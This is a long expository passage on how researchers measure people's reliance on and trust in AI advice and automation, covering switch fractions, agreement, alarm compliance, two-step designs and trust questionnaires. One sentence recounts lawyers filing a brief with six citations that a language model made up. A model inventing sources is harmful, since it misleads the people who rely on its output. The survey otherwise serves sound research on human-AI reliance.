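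The switch fraction leaves out partial movement as well as initial matches, so a doctor who goes from "certainly normal" to "probably normal" after seeing the software's suggestion counts as unmoved. On a multiple-choice question, advice may also persuade someone that their first answer was wrong without persuading them that the AI is right. If they then pick a third option, the measure does not count the change, even though it depended on the advice. The measure can also overcount reliance, because some people who switch would have changed their answer on a second look anyway. Trials without advice would help to estimate how many.

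The denominator also varies from person to person. In He and colleagues' experiment, each participant's results came from 12 questions. Someone who initially disagreed with the AI on only three of them could only have a switch fraction of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. People with different knowledge also disagree with the AI on different questions, so two groups can have different switch fractions even if they would respond to the same disagreement in the same way.

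Guo and colleagues assume that the person can make their own prediction and consults the AI's before deciding. Dr Brandt could not interpret the X-ray, so he does not meet the first assumption. An experimenter could make him guess before showing him the software's suggestion, but he would have little reason to keep his guess, and his switch fraction might depend more on his ignorance than on the software.

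The measure requires no correct answer, so it suits matters of judgement. In *Personalized to Persuade*, participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, then talked to an AI assistant and decided again. The assistant argued that the budget was too high but never said what to do. The researchers counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. Researchers who study conversational assistants may therefore have to decide what the advice was before they can count how many participants followed it.

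### Use and monitoring

Some systems perform a task themselves instead of offering advice that a person can accept or reject. A self-driving car, for example, steers without its driver first estimating the correct angle. Researchers can measure reliance on such a system by how often people use it or hand a task over to it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, suggests recording how often the driver activates the automation and when the driver is not correcting its steering or braking.

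Use can be a poor measure of reliance when people can switch a system on and then ignore it. Dr Amin never opened the software's suggestion when she read the X-ray, but a log of active sessions would count her as a user because the software was running. Similarly, a driver may turn on the automation and still watch the road as closely as before.

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, measured people's use of automation separately from their monitoring of it. They put 40 people in a driving simulator with automation that allowed them to watch videos but required them to take over when necessary. One drive was sunny and uneventful. Another had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and participants believed that part of their payment depended on how well the drive went. In the riskier drive, they took manual control more often and monitored more. In a third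 drive, the car swerved strongly for about 20 seconds at a time. Monitoring rose as soon as the swerving started and fell as soon as it ended.

Many monitoring studies use eye tracking, and the meaning of the results depends on where people look. A radiologist who keeps looking at the software's marks may be using them to decide, whereas one who keeps looking at unmarked parts of the X-ray is probably checking for something the software missed. The total time spent on the task would not separate the two. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues) tracked where participants looked while flying simulated drones, with or without an automated aid that monitored the aircraft's gauges. When the aid gave many false alarms, participants looked more at the gauges themselves, which left less attention for their other tasks.

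Requests for further data are easier to record than glances. Patton describes an experiment in which people could ask for more information before they accepted or rejected an automated suggestion. She distinguishes this from a glance because the person has to choose to open the information and then make sense of it. A log of requests will therefore miss quick checks but include fewer meaningless looks.

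People can monitor automation less without relying on it more. In another experiment that Patton reviews, people spent less time looking at the automated task when their workload increased, but they did not rely more on the automation's advice. They may have looked less because they were busy. To attribute a drop in checking to the AI, researchers need to know how much people would check under the same workload without the AI.

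### Compliance, and reliance on silence

Human factors researchers who study alarms use the word "reliance" more narrowly. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, which is acting on an alarm, from reliance, which is acting on the absence of one, usually by taking no precautions. For example, if a cockpit system warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot who responds to the warning is complying with the system, and a pilot who doesn't check for ice because there has been no warning is relying on it.

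| Behaviour | Term in research on alarms | Term in most research on AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting because the system raised an alarm | Compliance | Reliance |
| Not acting or checking because the system was silent | Reliance | Reliance |
| Either of these | Dependence | Reliance |

Readers can therefore end up comparing unlike results because both are called "reliance". In alarm research, a finding that some change "reduced reliance but not compliance" may mean that people followed as many alarms as before but checked more often when no alarm sounded. "Reduced reliance" more often means, in research on AI advice, that people followed less of the advice.

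Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed problems only reliance on silence. Their technical report, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, became a journal article in 2007. Each of the 32 students in the study used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 main trials, the gauge moved outside its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. The others had a voice alert that was perfect, gave 32 false alarms, or missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

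Dixon and colleagues measured compliance by how quickly students responded to a true alarm. Their average response time was 0.41 seconds with the perfect aid and 0.37 seconds with the one that missed failures, so misses had no apparent effect on compliance. Students whose aid gave false alarms averaged 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students without an aid took to notice a failure.

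The researchers measured reliance on silence by how well students followed the target before any alarm sounded. A student who trusted the silence could leave the gauge alone and concentrate on the joystick. As expected, misses made performance worse than it was with the perfect aid, but false alarms did too. This is surprising because the aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard the voice.

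Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to see the whole system as error-prone rather than distinguishing between kinds of error. The frequent alerts may also have distracted the students. Most groups had only eight students, and the aid gave false alarms on four-fifths of the trials without a failure, so the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the effect would be with a better aid. But it suggests that compliance and reliance on silence are not fully independent.

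### Reliance without a changed answer

The same experiment shows why researchers need to look beyond people's answers. Students whose aid gave false alarms agreed with 93% of its true alarms, compared with 96% for students with the perfect aid. By that measure the two groups complied about equally, but judging by response times, students in the false-alarm group seem to have agreed only after checking the gauge for themselves.

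Skipped checks are especially easy to miss when the person's first answer already matches the AI's. Suppose Dr Costa finds a collapsed lung and would normally compare the X-ray with the patient's previous one before finishing his report. This time he skips the comparison because he sees that the software has made the same diagnosis. His answer doesn't change, and the switch fraction leaves the case out because he and the software agreed from the start. But he has relied on the software for part of his checking, since he would have looked at the earlier X-ray if the software had suggested something else. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can similarly lead people to examine its reasoning less closely.

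*Personalized to Persuade* asked participants before and after the conversation how confident they were in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100, so it could detect a change in opinion even among people whose decision on the budget stayed the same. It treated this change as a measure of persuasion, separate from reliance. That seems right, because a change in confidence is not yet a change in behaviour. It becomes relevant to reliance when it affects what someone does next. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis might order a CT scan, but at 90% she might start treatment without one. If software suggests the same diagnosis and raises her confidence from 60% to 90%, she has relied on it in deciding to skip the scan, even though she had already reached the diagnosis herself.

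Guo and colleagues' definition gives no value for reliance when a person's first judgment already matches the AI's suggestion, but we can still ask whether the person would have acted differently without the suggestion. To test this, an experimenter could ask doctors for a first diagnosis, randomly show or withhold suggestions that match it, and count the further checks and tests they order.

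## Why agreement with an AI does not show reliance on it

Two people can hold the same belief for unrelated reasons. Suppose two friends both think the bakery is closed today. One read the notice on its door, and the other remembers that it never opens on Mondays. If the first friend had misread the notice, the second would still think the bakery was closed.

A doctor who would have made the same diagnosis whatever the software suggested agrees with it without relying on it. Comparing their reasons as well as their answers is only limited help in detecting reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* examines how people choose among AI advisers whose decisions and reasoning match their own in different ways. If an adviser recommends what someone already wanted to do, but for reasons she rejects, that is some sign that the decision was her own. But if the reasons match too, she may still have reached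 them alone. Two competent radiologists often reach the same diagnosis from the same features of an X-ray without speaking to each other.

Many studies still count how many final decisions match the AI's suggestion. Raees and Papangelis found that eight of the 22 experiments they reviewed reported the agreement fraction, the share of all final decisions that match. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes counting accepted and rejected advice as an approximation, because the count does not separate people who relied on the AI from people who already shared its judgement.

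### Two users who agree 80% of the time

In a two-step study, a final answer can match the AI's because the person started with that answer and kept it, or because she started with another and switched. Let m be the share of cases in which the first answer matches the AI's, and s the switch fraction. If nobody abandons an initial match, then

agreement = m + (1 − m)s

Here m is the agreement before anyone saw the advice, and (1 − m)s is the agreement added when people switched to the AI's answer. Suppose Anna and Ben each make 100 decisions with the same AI system. Anna has m = 0.75 and s = 0.20, and Ben has m = 0.50 and s = 0.60.

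| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that matched the AI's | 75 | 50 |
| First answers that differed | 25 | 50 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 5 | 30 |
| Final answers that matched | 80 | 80 |

Anna and Ben both agreed with the AI 80% of the time, but Ben changed six times as many decisions as Anna did. When their own answers differed from the AI's, Anna usually kept hers and Ben usually gave his up. Their final answers alone would not show this difference.

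How often a person's initial answer matches the AI's depends on what the person knows, what the AI gets right and which cases come up. If a hospital started sending its radiologists easier X-rays, they would probably agree with its software more often, even if they responded to disagreements exactly as before.

The assumption that nobody abandons an initial match seems safe for simple advice. Of the 70 changes that two-step readers made in Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged and 18 removed one that it had not flagged. Only five changes moved away from the AI's answer, out of more than 9,000 initial matches. The assumption is less safe when the AI gives reasons. A doctor who learns that the software reached her diagnosis by looking at the wrong part of the lung might well reconsider. If people abandon a fraction d of their initial matches, agreement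 becomes m(1 − d) + (1 − m)s.

### How much agreement to expect without reliance

A one-step study has no first answers, so nobody can observe m. But it is possible to work out roughly how often people would match an AI they ignored. Suppose each question has two possible answers, the person alone is right with probability h, and the AI is right with probability a. Their answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

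agreement without reliance = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a)

On a task with two possible answers, a person and an AI agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 67% of the time and an AI that is right 73% of the time will agree in about 58% of cases (0.67 × 0.73 + 0.33 × 0.27), even if the person never sees the AI's suggestions. If the person were right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, they would agree in 86% of cases. Agreement between competent people and AI systems will therefore tend to rise as the systems improve, whether or not anyone relies on them more.

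When a question has more than two possible answers, two wrong answers can differ. With k options and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the second part of the formula becomes (1 − h)(1 − a)/(k − 1). With four options, the 58% falls to 52%. It cannot fall much further, because most of the matches come from cases that the person and the AI both get right.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the AI is right or wrong. This is often false, because the same case, such as a blurred photograph, can be hard for both. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. In one part of the experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's judgement only if it differed from theirs. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs.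 Participants' first answers matched the AI's on 89% of the pairs it got right and 26% of those it got wrong. Their first answers were therefore correct on 89% of the pairs the AI got right, but on only 74% of those it got wrong.

If errors were independent, there would be matches on about 83% of all pairs. The actual figure was about 85%, so the formula is quite accurate overall. It is inaccurate on the AI's mistakes, where it predicts matches on 12% of pairs and the actual figure was 26%. The 26% is imprecise because each participant saw only three such pairs in this part of the experiment.

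Agreement can also be high because one answer is nearly always right. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, the form started with "no" selected for every finding, and the AI flagged only 11% of findings as present. A reader who submitted every form unchanged would therefore have matched the AI on 89% of findings, the same rate as the two-step group.

### When a match is evidence

Even agreement with an AI's wrong answer does not show that a person relied on it, because the person may have made the same mistake alone. On a question with two options, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer. If people are right 67% of the time and their errors are independent of the AI's, they will match about a third of its wrong answers without seeing any of them.

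*AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, counted "over-reliance" whenever a participant was wrong on a question that the AI also got wrong. It computed this rate for every group, including a control group that saw no AI suggestions. The control group's rate was significantly lower than the rates of the groups that saw suggestions, which is good evidence that the suggestions misled people. But the control group had nothing to rely on, so its rate measures only how often people make such mistakes unaided. The other groups' rates presumably also include many mistakes that participants would have made without the AI.

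*College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* defines "behavioral reliance" as the proportion of answers that match ChatGPT's final recommendation. It treats matches with incorrect recommendations as its main sign of harmful reliance, on the grounds that they require students to adopt inaccurate advice. But this measure also counts students who had made the same mistake before consulting ChatGPT. The study recorded first answers and coded revisions towards the AI separately, so it has the data to remove these cases.

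A match between a person's answer and an AI's is much stronger evidence of reliance when the person would have been unlikely to produce that answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues mention lawyers who filed a court brief containing six citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers could not have found these cases through their own research because the cases do not exist. Researchers can similarly plant distinctive errors in an AI's advice and look for them in people's work.

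The difference between agreement and reliance also matters for long texts. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often use a language model over many rounds of conversation, so there may be no first answer to compare with the last. They suggest measuring how much of the model's text ends up in the user's, for example by counting the edits needed to turn one into the other or by comparing meanings sentence by sentence. If a whole paragraph of the model's text appears word for word in someone's report, coincidence is implausible. A similar meaning is weaker evidence of reliance, because two people who know a subject will often make the same points.

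Even someone who copies a model's text may have relied on it only for the wording. For example, a manager who had already decided to close an office might paste in a model's paragraph explaining the closure.

### An experiment with both measures

In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) measured agreement, switching and trust in the same experiment. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition payments of 15 real students from a Portuguese dataset, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI system also made a prediction. The researchers randomly assigned people to a one-step or a two-step design, and to AI predictions with or without an explanation highlighting the three most relevant facts about the student. The experiment, which 298 people completed, ended with a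 trust questionnaire.

The researchers simulated the AI because real models predicted the outcomes with over 95% accuracy, which would have made it sensible to follow them every time. They fixed the AI's 15 answers in advance and made four of them wrong, so it was 73% accurate. In the two-step group, participants' first answers were 67% accurate.

In Spillner and colleagues' study, final answers matched the AI's in 73.3% of cases. When first answers in the two-step group differed from the AI's, participants switched 34.7% of the time. The accuracies were those in the example above, so people who ignored the AI would have matched it about 58% of the time. With m = 0.58 and s = 0.347, the decomposition gives an agreement of 0.72, close to the observed 0.733. The check is rough, because the 0.733 includes the one-step group, but it suggests that about four-fifths of the agreement would have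 occurred without the AI. Treating 73% as the level of reliance would therefore greatly overstate it.

People who agreed with the AI more also tended to switch to its answer more, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two measures. This correlation is not a good reason to use agreement as a substitute for switching, because some of it is automatic: every switch to the AI's answer also adds a match. Even so, differences in switching account for only about half of the variation in agreement. Much of the rest comes from differences in how often people's first answers matched the AI's. Spillner and colleagues note that someone whose first answers often match can agree with the AI a great deal while rarely changing an answer.

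Trust had a correlation of only 0.25 with both agreement and switching. Spillner and colleagues conclude that reported trust and reliance are related but distinct. They also suggest that some people may have trusted the AI because it agreed with them.

The two-step design increased overreliance. The odds of ending up with the AI's answer when it was wrong were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group as in the one-step group. This measures agreement, so it includes mistakes people would have made anyway. But random assignment should have given the two groups similar unaided answers, so those mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference. A bigger concern is that everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, and something about those four students may have made the AI's answer look better on a second reading.

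Whether the study used a one-step or two-step design had no significant effect on reported trust by itself, but the effect of the design depended on whether the AI explained its predictions. With explanations, average trust on a five-point scale was 3.34 in the two-step group and 3.09 in the one-step group. Without explanations, the averages were 3.20 and 3.25, respectively. Spillner and colleagues found no such interaction for agreement or overreliance. They suggest that previous studies may have disagreed about whether explanations raise trust partly because some used one step and others two.

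### Recovering answers that nobody recorded

Researchers can also estimate the switch fraction in a one-step setting. If they withhold the advice at random, the match rate without advice is an estimate of m. Rearranging the decomposition then gives the average switch fraction:

s = (agreement with advice − agreement without advice) / (1 − agreement without advice)

In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the recommendation raised the share of decisions that matched it from 69.9% to 75.5%. By the formula, the recommendation apparently changed about 19% (5.6/30.1) of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it. If seeing it also turned some matches into mismatches, the true switch fraction was higher.

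A control group provides only an average, so Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated how reliance varies between people and cases by building a statistical model of the answers people would have given without the AI's help. They asked 60 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Participants alternated between blocks of 48 photographs with the AI's help and blocks of 16 without it.

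The model uses the unaided blocks to estimate how able each person is and how difficult each photograph is. From these it calculates θ, the probability that a particular person would have labelled a particular photograph correctly alone. It then assumes that the person keeps an answer that matches the AI's, and otherwise switches to the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right,

probability of choosing the AI's answer = θ + (1 − θ)α

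This is the earlier decomposition, but with an estimated probability instead of a recorded match rate. If people would be right 60% of the time on their own but choose the AI's correct answer 80% of the time, α is 0.5. A similar formula covers the cases where the AI is wrong.

To check the estimates, Tejeda and colleagues ran a two-step experiment with 75 other people, whose switches they could observe directly. In both experiments, people were more likely to take the AI's answer when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when they had a more accurate AI. The exact probabilities did not match, but the similar overall pattern is encouraging for a method that estimates switching without observing it.

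The model assumes that a person who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the 15 wrong categories. But people and image classifiers are both much more likely to label a blurred dog "cat" than "oven". When a person and a classifier both choose "cat", the model will tend to attribute too much of the match to reliance. It also requires some unaided answers from the same people or the same kind of case, and many workplaces have none from after they installed the software.

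Later models account for differences in the form of assistance and in how people use it. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) covers several forms of assistance in one framework. When people answer before seeing the recommendation, it uses that first answer. When they see the recommendation immediately, or see only an explanation, it infers the answer they would have given unaided. *Mix and Match* treats a population as a mix of decision-maker types that use advice differently. This could matter in practice, since a hospital where a few doctors accept every suggestion needs a different response from one where acceptance is spread across all the doctors.

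All of these methods depend on assumptions about what people would have done alone. For someone like Dr Brandt, a model could estimate how often a guess would have been right, but the estimate would describe an answer he never had.

### How asking for a first answer changes behaviour

A two-step design, in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards, avoids these assumptions but may change the behaviour it measures. In Fogliato and colleagues' experiment, an early demonstration of this effect with experts, those who answered first found the AI less useful and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

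The difference in agreement came mostly from non-urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, one-step readers marked it as present 76% of the time and two-step readers 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps the one-step readers checked the X-ray for anything life-threatening regardless of what the AI showed, and let it guide them on the rest.

*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a larger effect among trainee teachers in China. They read descriptions of classroom situations and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. Half of the AI's recommendations contained a deliberate teaching error in professional-sounding language. Trainees who saw a misleading recommendation first ended up with both its plan and its reason 46.8% of the time, compared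 with 25.8% for those who made their own choice first. With good recommendations, the two groups matched the AI about equally often (66.2% and 65.2%).

Yan does not describe the 46.8% as acceptance of the advice, because there is no record of what trainees who saw the recommendation first would have chosen alone. Trainees who saw misleading recommendations first were less accurate than a third group that worked without AI, while those who chose before seeing the advice did not differ significantly from that group. So the misleading advice had an effect, and choosing first seems to have removed much of it.

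This is the opposite of what Spillner and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Yan's scenarios contained evidence against the misleading recommendations. In one, the AI inferred that a student was not engaged because he rarely spoke in class, although he took notes and finished his work. A trainee who had already worked through the description would have noticed the note-taking. Spillner and colleagues' participants had a table of grades and payments, which may have given them fewer grounds for disputing the AI's advice. The studies differ in many other ways, including how often the AI was wrong, so this explanation is only a guess.

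People may also be reluctant to reconsider an opinion once they have formed one. *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who saw an AI summary of product reviews after reading users' reviews often did not revise their opinion at all. People agreed more with the summary when they saw it first. The order changed both what people knew when they saw the summary and whether they had already formed an opinion.

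In Kokje and colleagues' face-matching experiment, participants agreed with the AI slightly more often when they answered before seeing its judgement (about 91% of cases) than when the judgement appeared alongside the photographs (about 89%). The 91% includes initial answers that already matched the AI's. Participants who answered first saw the AI's judgement only when they had disagreed with it, and they switched to it in 44% of those cases. Comparing that 44% with the 89% would misleadingly suggest that answering first halved the AI's influence, because the 89% includes all the easy pairs on which participants would have matched the AI anyway.

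The decomposition allows a fairer comparison. First answers matched the AI on about 85% of pairs. If participants in the immediate-advice condition would have started from the same answers, the AI raised agreement from 85% to 89% by changing about 29% of the judgements that would otherwise have differed from its own, less than the 44% who switched after answering first. The message may explain part of the difference, since it appeared only when the AI disagreed and so prompted people to look again.

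## How trust is measured and how well it predicts reliance

Patton cites a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues that found more than 30 measures of trust, including questionnaires, physiological readings and records of behaviour. Most of the evidence on whether trust predicts reliance comes from questionnaires, so it is limited by how well they measure trust.

### Three questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force that became a journal article in 2000. They asked people how closely various words related to trust and how similar the words were to one another, then used the resulting clusters to write 12 statements. Participants rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, and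 researchers often reverse the scores on these, so that a 2 becomes a 6, before averaging all 12.

Madsen and Gregor's Human-Computer Trust scale (2000) has 25 statements in five groups, which cover how reliable, competent and understandable the system seems, how much faith the user has in it, and how attached the user is to it. Körber's Trust in Automation scale (2019) has 19 statements, some about the system and others about its developers, the user's experience with similar systems, or automated systems in general.

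| Questionnaire | Statements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | "The system is dependable"; "I am wary of the system" |
| Madsen and Gregor | 25 | "The system analyzes problems consistently"; "I like using the system for decision making" |
| Körber | 19 | "The system reacts unpredictably"; "The developers are trustworthy" |

Suppose a radiologist finds her software accurate but doesn't understand how it works and wouldn't mind losing it. She could score high on the Jian scale but much lower on Madsen and Gregor's, which, unlike Jian's, includes statements about understanding and attachment. Her score on Körber's scale would depend partly on what she thinks of the company that made the software.

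Some researchers have borrowed questionnaires from more distant fields. The *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* reproduce 11 questionnaires from research on people and AI. One originally measured how credible people find celebrities in advertisements, and it includes a rating from "classy" to "not classy".

### What the scores may not measure

*How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux, 2021) surveys 83 papers, only 22 of which defined trust. Those 22 used 11 different definitions, three of which mentioned vulnerability. Vereschak and colleagues argue that without vulnerability, "confidence" is a better word than "trust". For example, a patient with a mild illness who accepts a safe treatment is confident in her doctor's advice, but she needs to trust that advice if the treatment could have serious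 side effects.

The questionnaires have a similar gap. Körber defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system's actions, but none of the statements in his questionnaire is about being vulnerable. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of questionnaires for human-robot interaction research, concludes that the final statements do not capture trust as he defined it. The Jian scale has a statement about harmful outcomes, but people can answer it about a system that could never harm them. If participants in an experiment lose nothing when an answer is wrong, their scores may reflect confidence more than trust. Vereschak and colleagues therefore advise researchers to give participants something to lose.

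The same database's entry on the Jian scale lists more basic problems. The original article did not define trust or report any test of whether the scale was consistent or valid. The researchers tested single words during development, but it is unclear whether anyone tested the finished statements.

In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019) examined whether the Jian scale could bias people's answers and found that it was skewed towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that people trust a system. Comparing two groups is safer if the skew affects both equally, but when most people already answer near the top, their scores can't rise much for a better system.

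Averaging the answers to all 12 statements also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. In a preregistered online experiment, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people observe trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and fill in the Jian scale. The statements fell into two groups, one for trust and one for distrust, and people's answers to one group were not just the reverse of their answers to the other. This makes sense if a system has both strengths and weaknesses. A doctor who knows that her software finds large clots but often misses small ones might agree that she is both confident in it and wary of it. Her average score would be the same as that of a doctor with no opinion.

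### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists have two standard ways to check that a questionnaire measures what it is supposed to. Convergent validity means its scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same construct. Discriminant validity means they correlate less strongly with measures of different constructs. For example, a new bathroom scale's readings should closely match those of other scales. They will also correlate with people's heights, since tall people tend to be heavier, but if they tracked height better than weight, the scale would be faulty.

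Two trust questionnaires should therefore correlate strongly with each other and less strongly with a measure of reliance. The second result means little without the first, because a questionnaire filled in at random would correlate with nothing and still pass any test of discriminant validity.

Trust questionnaires have weak convergent validity. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) reanalysed four flight-simulator experiments in which 129 students had filled in both the Jian scale and a version of Madsen and Gregor's scale that Chancey and colleagues (2017) had adapted to fit Lee and See's account of trust. Scores on the two were only weakly related. The Jian scale's trust statements predicted scores on each part of the other questionnaire to some extent, but its distrust statements predicted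 none of them.

The choice of questionnaire can change a study's conclusion. In one of the four experiments, students reported more trust in the automation on the Jian scale when they handled three tasks at once than when they handled two. On the other questionnaire, their trust was about the same in both conditions.

These weak correlations between questionnaires are more worrying than a weak correlation between a questionnaire and behaviour would be, because two questionnaires should correlate even if they measure somewhat different things. Someone in a good mood, or in the habit of ticking high numbers, will tend to score higher on both.

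### How strongly trust and dependence correlate

Patton looked for human factors studies that had measured both trust, with any kind of questionnaire, and dependence, through people's behavior. She found 14 articles, with a mean correlation of 0.15 between the two measures, although a later passage in the same chapter gives 0.13. At 0.15, differences in trust account for roughly 2% of the differences in dependence between people. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 55% of people with above-average trust would also show above-average dependence, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

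Patton describes the average correlation of 0.15 as a weighted mean. The weighting makes little difference, since the 25 correlations she lists average about 0.15 unweighted and about 0.16 when weighted by number of participants.

The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest comes from an experiment with six people. With so few participants, a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the experiment is almost no help in estimating how strong the relationship is. The next highest correlation is 0.47, found in two studies, of 23 and 26 people. In the largest study, with 360 people, the correlation was 0.30 for one kind of automation and 0.09 for a more advanced kind.

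The average might be too high or too low. One study reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance on the system's silence but gave no figure for the non-significant correlation between trust and compliance. Patton notes that this omission may have skewed the average. But she also counted agreement with the automation as a form of dependence. Agreement depends partly on how often people's own answers happen to match the system's, which would usually weaken the correlation between agreement and trust. Spillner and colleagues measured switching separately, but its correlation with trust was still only 0.25.

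Trust seems to have a stronger connection with monitoring. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and how much people looked at the automation or its data, meaning that people who trusted it more tended to check it less. She suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. However, her average comes from only three correlations, two from the same 35 people and one from six people. She left out the experiment that recorded requests for more information instead of glances, which found a positive correlation of 0.35. Including it weakens the average to −0.14. Ebinger and colleagues note that several driving studies have found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others have not.

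The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also finds that the average correlation between the two across people is low, and concludes that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

Patton does not conclude that trust is unimportant. An operator who has to depend on a system she distrusts may be under more stress and watch it more closely, leaving less attention for her other work. Two people could follow the same advice equally often but experience the job very differently. A hospital might care about such differences even if a trust questionnaire did not help predict which diagnoses its doctors would change.

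### Experiments in which trust and behaviour diverge

Other researchers have found gaps between trust and behaviour within single experiments. In *Towards a Trust Reliance Paradox?*, Schmitt, Wambsganss and colleagues (2021) gave 156 people advice from an algorithm, some of it incorrect. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes the task as answering multiple-choice comprehension questions with help from a conversational bot. Participants trusted incorrect advice less but still changed their answers to match it, which Schmitt and colleagues called a paradox.

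Trust may still have influenced reliance despite this gap, because people who trust a piece of advice less may still think it more likely to be right than their own guess. The same experiment also provides evidence that trust and reliance can move together. Telling people how accurate the system was increased both among those who received incorrect advice and decreased both among those who received correct advice.

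An earlier experiment by Wiegmann and colleagues (2001) compared people's estimates of a decision aid's reliability with their use of it. According to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, the estimates did not match use, which led Wiegmann and colleagues to question whether ratings and behaviour measured the same construct. But an estimate of reliability is a belief, and in Lee and See's account beliefs come before the attitude of trust. A doctor might think that software is right 90% of the time and still not trust it with a life-or-death diagnosis. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a gap between belief and use than between trust and use.

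Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) studied people who used an automated aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. Participants tended to prefer their own judgement even when the aid was more accurate. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers explained why it might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, including when the increase was unwarranted. Participants underused a good aid, but the experiment gives no reason to think that their trust and reliance were unconnected.

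Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. Robots*, measured behaviour that people are less likely to plan. Their 106 participants saw a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a simpler robot gripper point at one of two boxes, and an eye tracker recorded whether they looked at that box before an object appeared. Participants looked ahead for the human and humanoid hands but not for the gripper, although trust ratings for the gripper did not differ significantly from those for the human hand. Trust ratings did not predict how much participants used the pointing, and a model including both trust and hand type explained only 3% of the variation.

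Participants lost very little by looking at the wrong box, so "trust" may again mean little more than a favourable opinion here. The researchers also calculated each person's use of the pointing as the difference between two looking times. Such differences are often noisier than the times themselves, and therefore harder for any questionnaire to predict.

### Does a weak correlation mean two separate constructs?

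Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. Statisticians call the share of variation in a measure that is not random error its reliability. (A questionnaire's reliability in this sense has nothing to do with the reliability of an AI system.) If the errors in the two measures are independent,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

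Suppose the observed correlation between trust and reliance is 0.25, the trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.9, and the measure of reliance has a reliability of 0.5. The true correlation is then 0.25/√0.45, or about 0.37, and trust would still account for only about 14% of the differences in reliance. For the true correlation to be 1, the measure of reliance would need a reliability of about 0.07, so 93% of its variation would have to be random.

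The reliability of a behavioural measure depends heavily on how many decisions it includes. If a single decision has a reliability of 0.1, an average of three has a reliability of 0.25, and an average of 30 has a reliability of 0.77. The switch fraction is therefore very noisy for someone who disagrees with the AI only three times in an experiment. If everyone in the example disagreed with the AI only three times, the observed correlation of 0.25 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.53. Few studies report how consistent their behavioural measures are, so it is hard to know how much measurement error weakens the published correlations.

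The correction cannot make up for statements that leave out vulnerability, or for a behavioural measure that counts agreement as reliance. It also magnifies chance variation along with the correlation, so a corrected figure from a small study may be less informative than it looks.

*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* points out that psychologists find similar differences between questionnaires and behavioural tests of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse. A weak correlation between a questionnaire and a behavioural test may therefore be partly due to differences between the methods, whatever construct is being measured.

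#### General attitudes and specific acts

Lee and See used Ajzen and Fishbein's model to separate trust from reliance. Ajzen and Fishbein also argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific. Someone's opinion of exercise in general is a poor guide to whether she will go running on Tuesday, when it might rain or she might have to work late, but a better guide to how much exercise of all kinds she gets in a year.

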